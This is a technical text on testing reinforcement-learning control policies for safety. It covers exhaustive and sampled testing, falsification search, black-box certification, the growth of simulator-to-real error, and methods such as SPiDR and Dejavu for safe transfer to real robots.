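The guarantee does not cover training, since every new round begins with a policy that exceeds a limit by more than η. The theorem also assumes that each round finds the optimal policy for its current limits, which two of the suggested training methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, do not guarantee. In practice, the search for exceeded limits uses increasingly fine grids and can miss a narrow violation between grid points.

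Each limit still applies to an expected total cost. This suits the pesticide example, where the total amount reaching each part of the field matters. It suits collisions less well, because the theorem requires the costs to vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, but in a deterministic run from a fixed start, a small change in the policy can turn a near miss into a crash.

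## Testing the trained policy and moving to the real system

An engineer can test a trained policy by running it in the simulator, whatever method produced it. The strength of this evidence depends on which states the runs start from. The results also apply to a real machine only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

### Running every start

If a deterministic system can start in only a few states, running a deterministic policy once from each proves whether the policy is safe for the number of steps tested. Giacobbe and colleagues' Atari tests, for example, had 30 starts per game. The proof needs no confidence level or smoothness assumption.

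Testing a car from every combination of 200 marked positions and 40 speeds takes 8,000 runs, which is easy. If position and speed can each be any 32-bit number, there are 2^64 combinations, and a computer that completed a million runs per second would need about 585,000 years to test them all.

The policy tested must be the same one that will run on the machine, with random exploration switched off. Even rounding the network's weights to save memory produces a different policy, which must be tested separately.

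### Sampling starts

When there are too many starts to run them all, one can draw n of them at random from the distribution expected in use. If the policy fails with probability p, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this chance first drops below 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, rounded up to 2,995.

If 2,995 test runs finish without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many variables the state has, which is an advantage over testing on a grid, where the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

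In a deterministic environment, p is simply the share of starts from which the policy fails. Running the same start twice adds nothing.

Suppose the braking car coasts until the wall is 4.4 m away or less and then brakes fully. It starts 10 to 20 m from the wall at 3 to 4.01 m/s, with every combination of distance and speed equally likely. Up to 4 m/s it always stops in time. Above that speed it sometimes brakes too late, and overall about one start in 3,800 ends in a crash. A test of 2,995 random starts would find no crashes about 45% of the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of starts fail.

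The conclusion holds only for starts drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. If drivers later approach the wall at 4 to 4.05 m/s, the same policy crashes in about 13% of cases. If a new distribution makes no set of starts more than k times as likely as before, the failure probability is at most k times its old value. Here, most of the new speeds never occurred in the test, so no such k exists.

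A retrained policy also needs a new test with new starts, since even a small update can change what the policy does in any state. If engineers keep adjusting a policy until it passes the same 2,995 starts, the clean runs are no longer independent evidence. Fresh starts do not remove the problem completely. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing their own test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

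### Searching for failures

Falsification searches for a failure instead of estimating how common failures are. An optimiser varies the start state, and often disturbances such as wind, to minimise the smallest safety margin during the run.

In the car example, runs that start at 3.5 m/s end about 1 to 1.3 m from the wall, and runs that start at 3.9 m/s end 0.2 to 0.6 m from it. A search that tries to reduce this distance moves towards higher speeds and should soon find a crash that thousands of random runs can miss. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard testing is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety, and recommends adversarial search instead.

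The search only needs to run the system, so it suits a black box. According to *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), black-box search can be preferable even when the equations are known, if they are too complex to analyse. The same paper notes that reinforcement learning suits failures that take many steps to bring about, because the search then learns one policy rather than a long list of separate inputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes several tools that work like this. One of them, falsify, trains an adversary with a reward based on how close the system comes to breaking its specification. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) searches for the most likely failure, which is usually more useful to an engineer than one that requires a very unlikely event, such as an extreme gust of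 wind.

Replaying a failure the search finds once is enough to confirm that it occurs in the simulator. But detailed simulators are slow, so some methods do part of the search in faster, less detailed ones. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) then rechecks each failure in the most detailed simulator and rejects those that cannot happen there.

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that a policy satisfies a property, because the search does not cover the whole space. In *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (2019), the falsifier combines random start states with a gradient search. If a million or more trials find no counterexample, the paper concludes only that the policy "likely" satisfies the property. If the random starts were independent, a million runs from them without a failure would support a failure probability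 below about three in a million for starts drawn from the same distribution. The other points that the gradient search visits do not tighten this bound, because they are not random draws.

The two kinds of test therefore complement each other. It makes sense to search for failures first, fix the ones found, and then run the statistical test once on the final policy.

### CORE-RL: testing a policy that is itself a black box

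*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a statistical test for a company that buys a trained policy it cannot see inside. The company sends observations to the policy and receives actions, so both the policy and the environment are black boxes.

An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or its total safety cost exceeds a set limit. Counting both stops a vendor from passing with an agent that stays safe by ending every episode early. The test runs 10,000 episodes for each agent and noise setting, then calculates an upper bound on the failure probability using the Clopper–Pearson method, which remains exact when some runs fail. The agent passes if the bound is at most 5%. A correction for multiple comparisons makes the bounds hold jointly for all noise settings in a grid with 90% confidence.

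Far fewer runs can be enough to certify that an agent meets the 5% limit. For a single setting at 90% confidence, it is enough to run 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one failure, or 306 with ten. The larger sample matters when the agent's failure rate is close to the limit.

GS and colleagues trained agents with PPO, with TRPO (an algorithm that limits the size of each policy update), and with the Lagrangian version of each. The three Safety Gymnasium tasks involved a four-legged robot with a speed limit, a car and a simple point robot. Without noise, only 2 of the 12 agents passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. On the four-legged robot, the agent trained with ordinary TRPO failed the task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the cost budget in 99.8%, so it would have passed a test of task performance alone.

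Small errors in the observations did far more damage than small errors in the actions. The table gives the failure rates of the TRPO-Lagrangian agents under Gaussian noise at the 0.05 setting.

| Task | No noise | Noisy actions | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 0.8% | 13.1% | 92.0% |
| Car | 4.6% | 4.4% | 74.1% |
| Point robot | 2.9% | 3.1% | 38.9% |

The car agent failed certification without noise, with an upper bound of 5.1%, and passed with noisy actions, with an upper bound of 4.9%. Noise is unlikely to have made the agent safer. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so a pass or fail this close to the limit means little.

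Changing the layout of the car task raised the TRPO-Lagrangian agent's failure rate from 4.6% to 18.9% under a mild change and 15.8% under a hard one. For the PPO agent, the share of episodes over the cost budget rose from 19.5% to 90.9% under the mild change. Even ten thousand runs on the original layout provide almost no evidence about how an agent will perform on a changed one.

The paper's summary of another test describes the car agent as unreliable when its actions take effect late, which does not match the data. The agent passed in 7 of the 12 settings, including all those with the longest delay, and failed in all three settings without delay.

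The results are also weak evidence about hard constraints, because the test used a cost budget of 100 per episode. An agent could enter forbidden areas many times and still count as safe. When GS and colleagues lowered the budget to 25 for the point robot, the average upper bound under small bounded noise rose from 3.3% to 47.5%. A hard constraint allows no cost, so the failure rate under it can't be lower. A company could apply the same method to a hard constraint by counting any violation as a failure. Each task also had only one trained agent per algorithm, so the results apply to those agents and not to the algorithms in general.

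### How simulator errors grow

All these tests describe the simulator. To see what they imply for a real machine, let F(s) be the simulator's next state under the trained policy and G(s) the machine's. Suppose the two differ by at most δ in every state the machine reaches, and that F has a Lipschitz constant L. Let ŝ be the simulated state after t steps, s the real one, and e_t the distance between them. Then

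e_{t+1} = ‖F(ŝ) − G(s)‖
≤ ‖F(ŝ) − F(s)‖ + ‖F(s) − G(s)‖
≤ L × e_t + δ.

The first term is the old error, which the dynamics may stretch, and the second is the new error from this step. If both runs start in the same state, e₀ = 0, so the error is at most δ after one step, δ(1 + L) after two and δ(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps, the sum is

e_H ≤ δ(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or δH if L = 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a multi-step bound from the same ingredients for environments with randomness. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives:

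| L | Error after 20 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 1,378 |

With L = 1.1 and 20 steps, a policy that must not hit a wall in reality has to stay at least 0.57 m away from it in the simulator. If L is below 1, nearby states move closer together under the policy and the error never exceeds δ/(1 − L), so a policy that stabilises the system is easier to transfer. If L is above 1, the guarantee soon becomes useless as the run gets longer. A collision or other sudden contact can make L infinite, because two nearly identical states may then lead to very different ones.

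The braking car has L = 1.1 under full braking, if the distance between two states is the larger of their differences in position (in metres) and speed (in m/s). Suppose the simulated brakes deliver 2 m/s² and the real ones, on a wet road, 1.5 m/s². The speeds differ by 0.05 m/s after one step, so δ = 0.05, and the bound after 20 steps is 2.9. The true differences are 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed, so the bound is correct but almost three times the true distance.

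At that moment the simulated car has stopped, but the real one still needs 0.33 m to stop. The horizon H must therefore cover all 27 steps the real car takes to stop. The bound is then 6.1 m, while the true difference in stopping distance is 1.33 m.

### Why the simulator cannot reveal its own error

No experiment inside the simulator can measure δ, because the results would be the same whether the real machine behaved exactly like the simulator or had much weaker brakes. Running the simulator for longer or with finer time steps does not change this, and comparing it with a second simulator shows only how the two differ.

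Real measurements are necessary, but a finite sample gives only a lower bound on the largest error, as with a Lipschitz constant. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) instead use hardware tests to find an upper bound on the gap between simulator and real system that holds with at least a chosen probability. They add this bound to the simulator's model as an uncertainty, then design and check the controller in simulation, so they need the hardware only to measure the gap. They demonstrated the procedure on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one.

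A single δ for the whole state space is wasteful if the simulator is poor in only a few places. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) therefore computes a gap that depends on the state and the action. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to simulators with randomness by bounding the difference between a model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. Despite their titles, both papers measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Their results apply to a real machine only if the detailed simulator closely resembles it, which still has to be checked.

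### Training against many simulators

One can train a policy to tolerate differences between the simulator and the real system instead of measuring them. The usual method is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different values for properties such as mass and friction. If the constraint applies to the average cost over these versions, the policy may satisfy it and still be unsafe in the version that matches the real system.

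*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can stay within its cost budget in every simulator and exceed it in reality, even if every simulator is almost correct. In its example, one action can lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. The probability of reaching that state is ½ + ε in every simulator and ½ + 2ε in reality. The budget exactly equals the action's simulated cost, so the best policy in simulation uses the whole budget and exceeds it in reality, however small ε is.

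As and colleagues then prove a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) × average mismatch.

Here γ is the discount factor, L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's expected future cost, and the mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real next states. With γ = 0.99 and L_C = 1, a mismatch of 0.01 adds 0.99 to the bound.

The SPiDR paper states that L_C and the mismatch can be estimated only with data from the real system. Its algorithm, SPiDR, uses a substitute that needs no such data. At each training step, several simulators predict the next state, and SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to how much the predictions vary. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ.

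Suppose the car's simulators vary only in how well the brakes work, so their predictions differ only when the car brakes. Braking half as hard takes twice as many steps, but the variance in each step is a quarter as large, so the total penalty halves. SPiDR would therefore favor braking early and gently, which is sensible when the strength of the brakes is uncertain. But if every simulator models a dry road, the penalty doesn't account for a wet one.

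As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. SPiDR stayed within its cost budget on both, while ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. On the four-legged robot, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while an earlier robust method, RAMU, followed its commands in only 12% of trials. The comparison is convincing evidence that SPiDR's penalty helps, but it is weak proof of safety, because ten trials without a fall show only that the policy's failure probability is below 26%, at 95% confidence.

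The safety theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the true mismatch. A second theorem links the mismatch to the variance between simulators, but it assumes that reality is close to the mixture of simulators in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the dynamics are deterministic and the parameters vary continuously, this divergence is normally infinite, because the real next state is a single point to which the mixture gives zero probability. The theorem also excludes cases where the simulators' predictions collapse to one point, since the variance would then be zero even if the simulators shared an error. This exclusion is a real restriction for a deterministic black box, although As and colleagues call it mild because many real systems are noisy.

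Adding real data can narrow the gap between training and the real system. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) estimates a short list of numbers that describes the real environment. It bounds the real expected cost by the cost limit used in training plus a Lipschitz constant times the expected error of this estimate. If the error becomes negligible, the limit also holds on the real system.

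### Testing a new policy with an old policy's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that makes no assumption about the simulator's accuracy. It applies when a policy known to be safe already runs on the real system. A new policy is trained in simulation, and Dejavu is used to decide whether it may replace the old one before the new policy has run on the real system.

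The method uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs of the old policy that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. Each action's weight is the candidate's probability of choosing it divided by the old policy's, and a run's weight up to any step is the product of these ratios. For example, if the old policy coasts with probability 0.5 and the candidate with 0.6, 20 steps of coasting have a weight of 1.2^20, or about 38. The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the candidate's real cost. Dejavu accepts the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on this cost is within the limit.

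A bad simulator produces worse candidates, which need more real data to pass or never pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee. The confidence bound is valid at every sample size, so Dejavu can check it as data arrives and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

Dejavu also accounts for repeated testing. A fixed 5% risk per test would add up to 100% after 20 tests, so Dejavu divides a total risk α among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12, and so on, for a total of α. The full method reuses data after a rejection and carries the unused share of the risk forward after an approval. In the experiments, α was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The chance that any policy ever deployed exceeds its cost limit was therefore at most 10%.

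Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, repeating the training 20 times. Dejavu met its guarantee on all three and earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe. An older method for testing policies on recorded data was safe too but hardly improved on its first policy. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. The "real" environment in these experiments was another simulator, so Dejavu has not yet been tested on hardware.

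The method is poorly suited to hard constraints. It limits expected cost, and with a limit of zero no candidate could pass, because the upper bound is always above zero. It also needs policies that choose actions at random, and the old policy must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. If both policies are deterministic, then wherever they choose differently, the old policy's runs contain no evidence about the candidate's choice. Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as the main limitation. They also assume that runs are independent and that the real dynamics do not change.

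### When the premises fail

An exhaustive test must cover the simulator's hidden state as well as its visible state. If the simulator stores the previous solver step, for example, running every combination of position and speed proves nothing about it unless the test also covers the stored values. A statistical test doesn't have to cover every hidden value, because hidden values can be part of the random start. But they must vary in the test as they will in use, and no run may influence the next. GS and colleagues therefore reset the simulator before every episode.

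Unexpected randomness has a similar effect. Sangeerth and colleagues ran a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same start in the simulator Gazebo, using a controller designed for a deterministic simulator, and it collided in 44 runs. At that rate, a single test from that start has about a 96% chance of being collision-free, and 30 tests have about a one-in-four chance of all being collision-free. Chance and colleagues warn that game engines, which developers of self-driving cars often use for testing, are seldom deterministic because their designers prioritize performance. Repeating some runs and comparing the full states can reveal randomness, but matching results do not prove that there is none.

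Training can also steer a policy towards the simulator's mistakes if they make an action look more rewarding than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation and notes that it can get worse as an agent plans more inside a flawed model. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the shortest simulated path to the goal passes through a state from which the agent cannot recover in reality. The best policy in simulation then fails completely on the real system.

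This makes δ harder to measure. An engineer who compares the simulator and the machine under random actions, or under an older policy, may find only small errors, even though the new policy takes the machine into the one region where the error is large. The measurements have to cover the states the final policy visits, but collecting them with that policy means running it before anyone knows it is safe. A backup policy that engineers have tested on the machine can make those first runs less dangerous.

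Testing in a simulator is harmless only if the simulator is isolated. If a configuration error connects it to a real machine or network, any violations during the test happen in the real world.
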